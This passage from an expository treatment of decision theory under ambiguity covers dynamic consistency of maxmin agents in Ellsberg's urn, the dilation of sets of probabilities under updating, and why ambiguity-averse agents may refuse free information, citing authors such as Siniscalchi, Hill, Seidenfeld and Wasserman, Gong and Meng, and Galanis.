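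Gul and Pesendorfer's proxy rule leaves the agent indifferent, so the agent never strictly prefers to abandon either plan. But Hanany and Klibanoff describe a third option that makes agents using such rules reverse a plan too. After "not yellow", the agent may also take a hedge that pays 19/36 on both black and red, and so pays 19/36 for certain. In advance, the hedge is the inferior plan in both versions. It is worth about 0.31 against 1/3 for black when yellow pays 0, and about 0.65 against 2/3 for red when yellow pays 1. To stick to both plans after "not yellow", the agent's lowest probability for black in the first version and for red in the second must each be at least 19/36. No single set of posteriors can meet both conditions, because the two lowest probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. With the hedge available, the proxy agent and the full Bayesian agent both abandon their plans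 in both versions.

### Epstein and Le Breton's result

Perhaps the agent should give up consequentialism and let its preferences after E depend on the plan it was following. Machina and David Schmeidler suggested that an agent following plan g should prefer f to h after E exactly when, in advance, it preferred "f on E and g otherwise" to "h on E and g otherwise". This rule makes the agent dynamically consistent by construction.

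Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, showed that this is still not enough to allow Ellsberg's choices under otherwise standard assumptions. Suppose the agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after each observation, and that the later preferences come from the earlier ones by Machina and Schmeidler's rule. The agent must then be probabilistically sophisticated, which means that it ranks acts by the probabilities of their outcomes under a single distribution, though it need not maximise expected utility. It must also update that distribution by Bayes' rule.

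In the urn example, these assumptions rule out Ellsberg's choices. One of Savage's remaining axioms requires that an agent that would rather bet on red than on black for one pair of prizes do so for every pair, and likewise for black over red. Suppose the plan pays 1 on yellow. Since the agent prefers (0,1,1) to (1,0,1), it prefers black to red after "not yellow" when a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. By the axiom, it must also prefer black when a win pays 2 and a loss pays 1. Under Machina and Schmeidler's rule, it must then prefer (1,2,1) to (2,1,1) before the draw. These are ordinary bets on black and on red, with prizes of 2 and 1, so by the same axiom the agent must prefer (0,1,0) to (1,0,0), which contradicts Ellsberg's first choice.

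The second step of the chain fails for the maxmin agent, which values (2,1,1) at 4/3 and (1,2,1) at 5/4. If the agent follows Machina and Schmeidler's rule with a stored payoff of 1 on yellow, it will bet on red for prizes of 1 and 0 and on black for prizes of 2 and 1. We can then no longer infer a stable view of which colour is more likely from its choices after the observation. Someone who wants to keep both Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency must accept this instability or, like Hanany and Klibanoff, require only that the chosen plan remain best.

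### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

If an agent's preferences change in this way, its payoff depends on how it deals with the change. A naive agent ignores its future changes of mind. A sophisticated agent predicts them and plans around them. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even if another choice later looks better.

Naive and sophisticated agents behave identically in the original urn problem because they have no earlier decision in which foresight could help. Siniscalchi adds such a decision to a similar urn. Before the draw, the agent may accept a contract that pays 1/2 if the ball is black or red, and the original yellow payoff if it is yellow. An agent that accepts gives up the later bet. In the running example, the contract is worth 5/8 when yellow pays 1 and 7/24 when yellow pays 0. In each version, its value lies between those of the two betting plans.

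| Version and updating rule | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 1, full Bayesian | declines, then bets on black: 7/12 | accepts the contract: 5/8 | declines, then bets on red: 2/3 |
| Yellow pays 0, maximum-likelihood | declines, then bets on red: 1/4 | accepts the contract: 7/24 | declines, then bets on black: 1/3 |

The values are worst cases over the original set of priors. In the other two combinations of version and rule, the agent does not change its mind, so all three types decline the contract and carry out the best plan.

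The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one, but worse than it would if it could commit to betting on red. When yellow pays 1, it would pay up to 1/24 for a device that forced it to make that bet. The resolute agent needs no such device, but it violates consequentialism: when it bets, it must choose a bet worth 3/7 over one worth 4/9 because of a payoff on yellow that it can no longer receive.

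### Leading a naive agent into a sure loss

Naivety can do more harm than lowering an agent's guarantee. Suppose a naive full Bayesian agent starts with (1,0,1), a ticket that pays 1 on black or yellow, and a trader offers to exchange it for (0,1,1) for a fee of 1/20. The agent values the new ticket at 2/3 and the old one at 7/12. It accepts because the difference, 1/12, exceeds the fee.

If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1 and the agent has lost the fee. If it is not yellow, the trader returns and offers to exchange the bet on red for a bet on black for another 1/100. The difference between 4/9 and 3/7 is 1/63, which is more than 1/100, so the agent accepts again. The agent therefore loses money in every state, ending with its original payoffs minus 1/20 if the ball is yellow and minus 3/50 if it is not.

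The maximum-likelihood agent can also be made to pay for two switches that cancel out, if yellow pays 0 and the agent starts with a bet on red. It will pay up to 1/12 to switch to black before it gets any information, and up to 1/9 to switch back after learning "not yellow".

These trades depend on the agent being naive as much as on its ambiguity aversion. A sophisticated agent foresees the second exchange and refuses the first, while a resolute agent makes the first and refuses the second. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, makes this point against sure-loss arguments in general. Those arguments rely on the agent failing to anticipate its own choices, which is a fault whatever its attitude to ambiguity. The harder problem is that a sophisticated agent settles for a lower value.

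### Consistent planning

Sophistication needs a precise definition when a problem has many stages. The economist Robert Strotz proposed one in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. At each point, a sophisticated person chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Siniscalchi develops this idea, called consistent planning, for choice under ambiguity.

The procedure starts from the last decisions and works backwards. At each decision point, the agent considers only continuations that it will in fact carry out, given its later preferences, and keeps the ones it likes best at that point. If the agent will be indifferent between several options later, its earlier preferences break the tie. For the full Bayesian agent with yellow paying 1, the procedure first eliminates the bet on red and then compares the contract, at 5/8, with the bet on black, at 7/12.

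Strotz and many later economists described this as a game between successive selves of one person. Siniscalchi objects that a person's beliefs about their own future choices are not observable, and replaces the game with preferences over decision trees. In each of three trees, for example, yellow pays 1. After "not yellow", the first allows only a bet on red, the second only a bet on black, and the third either bet. The sophisticated full Bayesian agent prefers the red-only tree to the black-only tree, but is indifferent between the black-only tree and the one that allows either bet. It must therefore expect to bet on black when both bets are allowed, even though it prefers red beforehand.

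The same method measures how much the agent will value a bet after an observation. An observer offers trees in which the agent, after "not yellow", can choose between the bet on black and a sure payment x. If the agent values such a tree in advance as it would if x were the only option, it expects to take x. The full Bayesian agent expects to take x once x exceeds 4/9.

Under Siniscalchi's central axiom, an agent is indifferent to losing options at a later decision if it would strictly prefer every remaining option to every removed one. A second axiom covers ties, and a third rules out temptation by options available at the start. The three axioms all hold exactly when the agent values every decision tree the same as that tree's consistent-planning solution. The result does not depend on maxmin or on a particular updating rule.

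Ties need a separate axiom, as the proxy rule shows. After learning "not yellow", the proxy agent is indifferent between black and red, so it follows its earlier preferences and bets on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 1. If the central axiom also covered ties, removing either colour would have to leave the agent indifferent in advance, which would rule out Ellsberg's choices. Siniscalchi shows that, under mild conditions, this stronger axiom would restore a version of the sure-thing principle.

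Consistent planning gives definite predictions where dynamic consistency fails, but it does not remove the failure. Hanany and Klibanoff complain that no theory based on working backwards can produce Ellsberg's choices in the dynamic urn. This is true of the agent's final bets, since under full Bayesian updating it bets on black in both versions. The agent's ambiguity aversion still shows in its wish to commit to red, but that wish does not change its bets if it has no way to commit. The same wish can lead it to refuse free information.

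### Hill's objection: the wrong contingencies

Hill thinks the whole conflict comes from a mistake about what the agent is planning for. Someone who states a preference between (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) may expect to learn the exact colour, or nothing at all, so the preference is not by itself a plan for what to choose after learning "not yellow". Hill therefore applies dynamic consistency only to the signals the agent thinks it might receive. If the agent would prefer f to g after each of these signals, it must prefer f to g now.

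Suppose the agent thinks it may either learn whether the ball is yellow or learn nothing. When yellow pays 1, it would bet on black after "not yellow" and on red after learning nothing. Because these later preferences disagree, Hill's condition allows the agent to prefer either bet in advance. Hill also proves that, for any collection of two or more signals and any posterior sets the agent expects to have after them, some ambiguity-averse preference in advance satisfies the condition. Consequentialism holds throughout, because preferences after a signal depend only on the posterior set.

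In the urn example, let q be the probability that the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it does, it expects to hold the full Bayesian posteriors, and the probability of yellow ranges from 1/4 to 5/12 as before. If it learns nothing, it keeps its original set C. Hill's construction combines these in every possible way, which gives the following values in advance.

| Plan | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
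|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 1/3 − 2q/27 | 7/12 |
| Bet on red | 1/4 | 2/3 − 2q/21 |

Black is better for any q when yellow pays 0, and red is better when yellow pays 1 as long as q is below 7/8. An agent that thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance of learning nothing can therefore make Ellsberg's choices without violating Hill's condition. If the chance is exactly one in eight, the agent is indifferent in the second choice.

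But the dynamic urn problem specifies that the agent will learn only whether the ball is yellow, so q is 1. Red is then worth 4/7 when yellow pays 1, which is less than 7/12, and the agent plans to bet on black in both versions. Hill proves that an agent that satisfies the condition and expects to learn exactly which event in a partition has occurred must have a set of priors that is rectangular for that partition. No such set produces Ellsberg's choices here. If the agent keeps the original set C, it violates Hill's condition as well as the usual one.

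Hill replies that an agent with Ellsberg's preferences evidently does not believe it faces this tree, so the analyst should recheck the model. This is a fair answer to a critic who infers inconsistency from the static choices alone. It is less convincing when the agent has been told exactly what it will learn, because the agent must then change its set of priors when it hears about the signal, before it has observed anything. The contents of the urn have not changed, and the agent still knows that 40 of the 120 balls are black. Yet if it keeps the same ranges for the probability of yellow and the probability of black given "not yellow", the probability of black in its new set ranges from 7/27 to 3/7. The same oddity appears in Hill's own example, where an investor has solid evidence that one outcome has probability 1/3, but the set of priors constructed for the investor allows that probability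 to be anything from 5/18 to 17/36.

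## How evidence can widen a set of probabilities

When a full Bayesian agent learns that the ball from the urn is not yellow, its probability for black goes from exactly 1/3 to a range of 4/9 to 4/7. The new probability is less precise, but black is now more likely under every prior. If the ball had been yellow, the agent would have known that it was not black. With some other signals, the agent knows in advance that its range for a particular event will widen whatever it observes. This is called dilation.

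To define dilation, write P̲(A) and P̄(A) for the lowest and highest probabilities that the set of priors gives to an event A. A signal is a list of possible observations, exactly one of which will occur. It dilates A if, for every observation B on the list,

$$\underline P(A\mid B)\;<\;\underline P(A)\;\le\;\overline P(A)\;<\;\overline P(A\mid B).$$

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this strict dilation. They also use a weaker version in which one end of the range may stay the same. The conditional bounds depend on the updating rule, so a signal can dilate an event under one rule and not under another.

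### The matching example

Someone tosses two coins independently. Coin X is fair. Coin Y lands heads with a fixed chance θ, and the agent knows only that θ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent sees neither coin and learns only whether they landed on the same side. It wants to know whether X landed heads.

The probability of a match is ½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½, whatever θ is. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(X\text{ heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\theta/2}{1/2}=\theta,\qquad P(X\text{ heads}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{(1-\theta)/2}{1/2}=1-\theta.$$

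Before the signal, every prior gives heads on X a probability of 1/2. After either signal, the updated probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst-case value of a bet that pays 1 on heads therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.1, and the same is true of a bet that pays 1 on tails.

Maximum-likelihood updating and Kovach's threshold rule give the same range, because every prior assigns the same probability to a match. For Dempster-Shafer updating, the highest probability of "heads and match" is 0.45 and the highest probability of a match is 0.5, so the upper probability of heads is 0.9. The upper probability of tails is also 0.9, so the lower probability of heads is 0.1. One has to do this calculation directly, because the set of priors is not the core of a convex capacity. "X is heads" and "match" each have a lower probability of 1/2, but the lower probabilities of their union and intersection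 are 0.55 and 0.05, which add up to less than the 1 that convexity requires.

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, use the same numbers with the roles exchanged. Their agent sees the fair coin and wants to know whether there was a match. Whichever way the coin lands, the probability of a match widens from 1/2 to the range 0.1 to 0.9.

### When a signal dilates an event

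A match is strong evidence that X landed heads if coin Y nearly always lands heads, and equally strong evidence that X landed tails if Y nearly always lands tails. The agent does not know which way Y is biased, so it does not know which outcome the match supports.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation always involves this kind of uncertainty, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) reviews their conditions. Suppose a signal strictly dilates A, and take any prior p that gives A its lowest probability after observation B. Then p(A | B) is below P̲(A), which is at most p(A), so A and B are negatively correlated under p. By the same reasoning, they are positively correlated under any prior that gives A its highest probability after B. Because the set of priors is convex, it contains a continuous path from the first prior to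 the second, and A and B must be independent somewhere along that path. If a signal strictly dilates A, the set must therefore contain a prior under which the observation is irrelevant to A. In the matching example, that prior has θ = 1/2.

The urn fails this test because black and "not yellow" are positively correlated under every prior. So an agent can abandon its plan without any dilation.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman also gave a sufficient condition for this widening. For each observation, A and the observation must be negatively correlated under some prior that gives A its lowest initial probability, and positively correlated under some prior that gives A its highest. Updating then moves the first prior's probability of A below the old range and the second's above it. The matching example meets this condition easily, because all the priors agree on heads beforehand.

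When the priors disagree about A beforehand, the necessary conditions differ from the sufficient ones. Pedersen and Wheeler tried to give a single condition that is both, for any set of priors, closed or not, and for signals with any number of possible observations. For each observation, all priors whose conditional probability for A is close enough to the lower bound must make A and the observation negatively correlated, and all those close enough to the upper bound must make them positively correlated. In the matching example, "close enough" means within 2/5, the distance from 0.1 or 0.9 to 1/2, where A and the observation are independent.

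This condition is too weak. Suppose a signal has two equally likely observations, and the set contains two priors and their mixtures. One prior gives A a probability of 0.4 after the first observation and 0.5 after the second, and the other gives it 0.6 and 0.1. The correlations have the required signs, but A's range is 0.35 to 0.45 beforehand and 0.4 to 0.6 after the first observation, so its lower bound has risen. For two-way signals, Seidenfeld and Wasserman's exact condition also requires the correlations to be strong enough to outweigh the priors' initial disagreement about A. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) give other cases in which Pedersen and Wheeler's characterisation fails, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, Pedersen and Wheeler accept a counterexample and repair the result. They also point out that one event can dilate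 another without being dilated by it, even though correlation is symmetric.

Dilation is hard to avoid. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that if an agent is unsure of the probability of even one event, and can toss independent coins of suitable known bias, some event will dilate. If θ were between 0.6 and 0.9, a match between X and Y would be evidence for heads on X under every prior, so there would be no dilation. But if the agent adds a third coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, the event "Y and the third coin both land heads" has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and learning whether that event matches X dilates the probability of heads on X.

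Ordinary statistical models have the same problem. Statisticians often build a set of priors by taking one distribution and allowing a small share of its probability to be reassigned in any way. If the starting distribution makes two events independent, any such share, however small, produces dilation. With two independent fair coins and a share of 10 percent, the probability of heads on the second coin ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 before the agent sees how the first coin landed, and from about 0.41 to 0.59 afterward. According to *Divisive conditioning* (1997), dilation persists in some models of this general kind even as data accumulate.

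Some sets never produce dilation because of their shape. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider sets of distributions around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, where rearranging any density in the set gives another in the set. Such a set never produces dilation if and only if it consists of all the densities whose highest value is at most some fixed multiple, however large, of their lowest.

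### Observations that erase what the agent knew

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern study an extreme case in which the agent knows how likely its target is but nothing about how the observation relates to that target. In their example, a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which.

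In the simplest version, the target and the observation are each either 0 or 1. The target is 1 with a known probability p, say 1/3, and the set of priors contains every joint distribution consistent with this. Suppose a full Bayesian agent observes a 1. Under one prior, the observation is 1 exactly when the target is 1, and under another, it is 1 exactly when the target is 0. Other priors give every probability in between, so the agent's probability that the target is 1 widens from exactly 1/3 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Observing a 0 would have had the same effect.

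Now suppose the agent has to guess the target and loses 1 if it is wrong. If it ignores the observation, it guesses 0 and is wrong with probability 1/3. If it updates, either guess could be certain to be wrong, so it minimizes its worst-case expected loss by guessing at random, which is wrong half the time. In general, the expected loss is min(p, 1 − p) if the agent ignores the observation and 1/2 if it updates. When p is 0.01, it is wrong 1 percent of the time instead of 50 percent if it ignores the observation. These figures hold under every prior in the set, so ignoring the observation does better whatever the true relationship between the observation and the target is.

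This is also a case of dynamic inconsistency. When p is 1/3, the best plan in advance is to guess 0 whatever happens, but after either observation the agent would rather guess at random.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that no plan has a better worst case than ignoring the observation, for any loss that depends only on the guess and the target. One of the priors makes the observation independent of the target, so under that prior no use of the observation can beat the best fixed guess. That guess has the same expected loss under every other prior. The same argument applies to bets on X in the matching example, where θ = 1/2 makes the observation independent of X.

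Maximum-likelihood updating would leave the probability at 1/3, but for a poor reason. It keeps only the priors under which a 1 was certain to appear, and an observation that was certain carries no information. If the agent had observed a 0, it would have kept only the priors under which a 0 was certain.

Whether the agent should ignore the observation depends on how much it knows. If it knew the joint distribution, it should use the observation, and with partial knowledge the answer depends on the details. The answer can also change if the loss depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the loss from a wrong guess is 2 when the target and the observation differ, and 1 when they are the same. For p between 1/3 and 2/3, the best plan is to guess the observed value with probability 1/3 and the other value with probability 2/3, which gives an expected loss of 2/3. If the agent always guessed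 0, its expected loss could be as high as 1 when p is 1/2. The agent also still wants to follow the best plan after updating.

### Contraction and sure loss

Updating can also cause contraction, where the new range of probabilities lies inside the old one whatever the agent observes. In a third case, called sure loss, the new range always lies entirely above the old one or always entirely below it. Gong and Meng find contraction as troubling as dilation, because an agent that would rule out the same probabilities after any observation should have ruled them out already.

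Full Bayesian updating with a closed set of priors can produce neither. Under the prior that gives A its lowest probability, that probability is an average of the conditional probabilities of A given each possible observation, so at least one of these is no higher than the lower bound. The lower bound therefore can't rise after every possible observation, and by the same argument the upper bound can't fall after every one. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) show in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* that even when the set is not closed, contraction (which they call "constriction") requires an experiment with infinitely many possible outcomes.

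Dempster-Shafer updating can produce both. One of Gong and Meng's examples, taken from Andrew Gelman, resembles the matching example. A boxer fights a wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports either that "the boxer won" and "the coin landed heads" are both true or both false, or that exactly one of them is true. The model leaves open both the boxer's chances and any relationship between the fight and the coin. Under Dempster-Shafer updating, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, so there is no dilation. But the boxer's chance of winning, which could initially be anything from 0 to 1, becomes exactly 1/2 whatever the witness reports.

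Another of their examples is the three prisoners problem. One of three condemned prisoners, chosen at random, will be pardoned. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to be pardoned, the guard can name either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Let δ be the probability that the guard names B in that case. If the guard names B, A's chance of survival is δ/(1 + δ), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. Dempster-Shafer updating gives 1/2 by taking δ to be 1. If the guard names C, it also gives 1/2, by taking δ to be 0.

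| Event | Before | Full Bayesian, after either observation | Dempster-Shafer, after either observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X lands heads (matching example) | 1/2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Coin lands heads (boxer example) | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Boxer wins | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner A survives | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, an agent that uses Dempster-Shafer updating would sell for 0.35 a ticket that pays 1 if A survives, then buy it back for 0.45 whichever name the guard gives. The agent loses 0.10 either way, which is why this is called a sure loss. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example with urns K and U, Dempster-Shafer updating also causes a sure loss, while full Bayesian updating widens the probability of K from 1/2 to between 2/5 and 2/3.

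In *Comment*, a reply to Gong and Meng, Wheeler (2021) treats avoiding sure loss as a basic requirement of rationality. This requirement rules out Dempster's rule, except in special cases where the rule avoids sure loss, and leaves full Bayesian updating, which can dilate the set of probabilities.

### Defect or accurate report

Wasserman and Seidenfeld state a principle that dilation violates. If the agent would reject a gamble after every possible observation, even with some small fixed bonus added, it should reject the gamble now. In the matching example, suppose a gamble wins 1/2 if X lands heads and loses 1/2 if it lands tails. It is worth 0 before the signal, so the agent finds it acceptable. After either signal it is worth −0.4, and the agent would reject it even with a bonus of 0.3. Wasserman, but not Seidenfeld, says such violations are unacceptable. Both find it curious that Peter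 Walley, a leading theorist of lower probabilities, does not object to them, even though he calls it incoherent to violate the corresponding principle that a gamble acceptable after every observation should be acceptable now.

Gong and Meng trace the problem to using different values of θ for different signals. The lowest probability of heads comes from θ = 0.1 after a match and from θ = 0.9 after no match, but coin Y has only one true bias. For any given θ, the probability of heads is θ after a match and 1 − θ after no match, so the two always add up to 1. An agent that looks only at the two ranges loses this information and can assume the lowest probability after both signals, although no single value of θ would justify both assumptions. Gong and Meng compare this to overfitting, because the agent picks a new distribution to suit each observation.

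The best defence of dilation is that an agent who still gave heads a probability of 1/2 after a match would be acting as though it knew that Y was fair. In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, Constantinos Goutis made the general point that the agent never knew much about how the event and the observation are related, and that this ignorance was hidden when one considered the event alone. In their reply, Wasserman and Seidenfeld agree that conditioning reveals this indeterminacy rather than creating it.

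Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial that makes the defence more intuitive. Two patients receive different treatments, assigned at random. Before the assignment, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other, because the situation is symmetric. Once the agent learns who got which treatment, the probability depends on which treatment is better. The agent may know nothing about that, so it would be strange to insist that the probability is still exactly 1/2.

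Wheeler thinks dilation seems paradoxical only because people reason as though the event and the observation were independent. An earlier paper by Pedersen and Wheeler, *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), notes that dilation cannot occur if the agent knows that the two are independent. It distinguishes "proper" dilation from "improper" dilation, which arises when a model leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related. Only improper dilation is a mistake, and the agent can correct it by adding the missing information to the model. The matching example is proper, because the agent knows that the two coins are independent of each other, but not that X is independent of the signal.

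How much dilation matters also depends on what the set of priors represents. More careful thought can shrink the set and reduce the dilation if the set stands for a single distribution that the agent hasn't yet worked out, but not if it is a complete description of the agent's beliefs. Gong and Meng add that if lower and upper probabilities are the prices at which an agent would buy and sell bets, a wider range only means that the agent turns down more bets. But a maxmin agent that has to bet on heads or tails can't turn both down.

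The defenders argue persuasively that someone who hears only that the coins matched, and knows nothing more about Y, has no grounds for believing a narrower range than 0.1 to 0.9. That doesn't mean the agent should act on the worst case in that range, and Grünwald and Halpern's example shows how badly doing so can turn out. Wheeler would keep full Bayesian updating and choose a decision rule under which free information never makes the agent worse off in expectation. He admits that no single rule is clearly best, and that critics are partly right that this only postpones the problem.

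## Why an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse free information

An agent with a single prior meets Wheeler's requirement automatically. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that if such an agent updates by Bayes' rule, it never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. A maxmin agent has no such guarantee and will sometimes pay to avoid the information.

### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent must choose one act f from a fixed list, either now or after learning which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred. The information is free if it costs nothing and leaves the available acts and the utilities of their outcomes unchanged. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, note that this definition excludes some apparent counterexamples. If a friend reveals the murderer in a detective novel before the agent decides whether to read it, the agent pays nothing, but the information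 isn't free because it makes the novel less enjoyable.

If the agent chooses now, its expected utility is

$$\max_f\ \sum_k P(E_k)\,\mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E_k].$$

If it waits for the information, its expected utility is

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\ \max_f\ \mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E_k].$$

Let f* be the act the agent would choose now. The agent can still choose f* after each observation, so every maximum in the second formula is at least as high as what f* gives after that observation. Adding these up shows that the second value is at least as high as the first. The two are equal only if f* is still among the best acts after every observation with positive probability.

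This proof uses P both to value the options in advance and to determine what the agent will choose later. A maxmin agent makes its later choice by a different standard. After Eₖ it picks the act with the highest value of

$$\min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)\mid E_k].$$

That act has a better worst case than f* given Eₖ, but its expected utility may be lower than that of f* under some priors. The later choices can therefore form a plan whose worst case, evaluated before the information arrives, is lower than that of f*.

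### What the agent would pay

In the matching example, the agent learns only whether the fair coin X landed the same way as coin Y, whose chance θ of heads it does not know. Suppose it can choose between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if X landed heads. Without the signal, it takes the bet, which is worth 0.5 for every θ. After either signal, it values the bet at only 0.1, so it takes the 0.4.

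A sophisticated agent foresees this. It expects to end up with the sure payment of 0.4 if it sees the signal and with a bet worth 0.5 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing it. For any sure payment s between 0.1 and 0.5, the agent would pay up to 0.5 − s, which is 0.39 when s is 0.11. If s is below 0.1, the agent bets regardless of the signal and has no reason to avoid it.

An agent with any single prior from the set would have no reason to refuse the signal. If it knew θ was 0.9, it would bet after a match and take the 0.4 otherwise, receiving 0.65 on average, so the signal would be worth 0.15. If the known θ were between 0.4 and 0.6, betting would be at least as good as taking the 0.4 after either signal, so the signal would neither help nor hurt the agent.

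Bradley and Steele explain the puzzle by comparing the set of priors to a committee. Each member would be glad to see the signal if that member alone made the later choice. But the committee decides by maxmin, and its members disagree about which signal favours heads. After a match, the member who thinks θ is 0.1 gives heads a probability of 0.1. After a mismatch, the member who thinks θ is 0.9 gives heads that same probability. The committee therefore takes the 0.4 either way. All the members can predict this, so they agree in advance to pay not to see the signal.

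The fee depends on the agent's expecting to change its mind. A resolute agent can choose any of four plans for using the signal.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet after either signal | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Bet only after a match | θ/2 + 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | (1 − θ)/2 + 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Take 0.4 after either signal | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to bet regardless of the signal, which is worth the same as betting without seeing the signal. A resolute agent would therefore pay nothing to avoid the signal. A naive agent would not pay either, because it wrongly expects to carry out the same plan. If the naive agent sees the signal, it ends up with 0.4.

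The sophisticated agent still values some information. If it knew θ was between 0.7 and 0.9, a match would favour heads under every prior. It would then bet after a match and take the 0.4 after a mismatch. Its worst-case expected payoff would be 0.55, so it would pay up to 0.05 to see the signal.

In Bradley and Steele's own example, ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to each, in unknown proportions. A fair coin selects an urn, and the agent can bet on drawing black from it, winning 3 or losing 1. If the agent doesn't know which urn was selected, the bet is worth 1. If it does know, the bet's expected payoff can be anything from −1 to 3, so the agent declines and gets 0. It would therefore pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it faces. Bradley and Steele credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) with a similar sequential problem, and with a case like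 the detective novel, in which ignorance is valuable in itself.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent with a single prior can also be rationally required to reject free and relevant information, if it is unsure whether it will update by Bayes' rule. The maxmin agent's position is odder, because it knows exactly how it will update and approves of the rule, yet still wants to prevent the resulting choice.

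### From inconsistency to refusal

An agent may prefer not to receive information even if it causes no dilation. In the urn example with yellow paying 1, suppose a full Bayesian agent can bet on black or red immediately, or first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it learned that the ball is not yellow, it would switch from red to black, which lowers its ex ante worst-case expected payoff by 1/12. A sophisticated agent will therefore pay up to 1/12 not to learn. A maximum-likelihood agent will pay up to the same amount when yellow pays 0.

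Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* sets out the general argument, which Peter Wakker gave in 1988. Suppose two acts pay the same if E does not occur, and the agent prefers the first now but will prefer the second if it learns that E has occurred. Investigating whether E has occurred would give it the second act's payoffs instead of the first's, so it must strictly prefer not to investigate. The argument applies to any theory that allows such reversals, including theories of choice with known probabilities. In one of Ye's examples, a risk-averse agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes chooses between two lotteries that both pay nothing if a particular event occurs. It prefers one lottery now but would prefer the other if it learned that the event had not occurred, so it would rather not find out.

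Being indifferent after learning something usually doesn't stop an agent from refusing free information, because a small change in the prizes can break the indifference. An agent that judges plans by maxmin but updates by Gul and Pesendorfer's proxy rule is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black after "not yellow" when every color pays 1. Suppose red pays 0.9 instead, while black and yellow still pay 1. In advance, the agent values the plan to bet on red at 0.625 and the plan to bet on black at about 0.583. After "not yellow", however, it strictly prefers black, so it will pay up to the difference, about 0.042, not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

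Galanis proves a converse. He calls information valuable if, for every list of available acts, the agent prefers a more detailed signal to a less detailed one. For a broad class of preferences over money that includes maxmin, information is valuable exactly when the agent's later preferences never contradict its earlier ones. More precisely, if acts f and g pay the same outside an event E and the agent finds f at least as good as g after observing E, it must also find f at least as good as g in advance.

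If this condition fails, Wakker's argument yields a signal the agent would refuse. If it holds, we can take the act the agent would choose without the signal and, one observation at a time, replace its payoffs with those of the act the agent would choose after that observation. In advance, the agent considers the plan at least as good after each replacement, so it considers the final plan at least as good as the original act. For this result, Galanis needs less than full consequentialism. He requires only that if the agent would prefer f to g after E given some earlier choice, it would also prefer f to g after E when its earlier choice was f.

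Galanis also defines a weaker standard. Information is weakly valuable if the agent would accept some mixture of its payoffs with and without the signal in place of its payoffs without the signal. Some ambiguity-averse preferences meet this standard, but those in the matching example do not. In that example, the agent gets a sure 0.4 with the signal and a payoff worth 0.5 without it. A mixture that puts weight a on the sure 0.4 is worth 0.5 − 0.1a, which is less than 0.5 for any positive a.

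### Does refusal show that ambiguity aversion is irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices fail a test of rationality borrowed from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision, with no new information. People who judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts fail, since they are typically embarrassed once somebody explains the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices should be embarrassed too, once they see what those choices lead to in problems with several stages. In their view, so should a statistician who prefers not to look at available data, or anyone willing to pay not to see evidence.

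They find this aversion to information particularly strange in a theory of ambiguity. Economists introduced ambiguity to describe people who lack reliable information, so we would expect them to value information at least as much as anyone else.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people can have good reasons to limit their own future choices. A player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because they can't reason themselves out of a craving. They think the ambiguity-averse agent has no such reason, because it is protecting itself against its own way of representing uncertainty, which it could change. They suggest that the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments come from a habit that serves them well when an opponent can manipulate the odds, but that they misapply to urns nobody is manipulating.

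Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the refusal reflects a trade-off between information and commitment, so the example does not isolate an attitude to information. In the urn problem, an agent that declines to learn about yellow also ensures that its present preferences will determine its bet. Siniscalchi compares this to a person who prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 2. The choice does not show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

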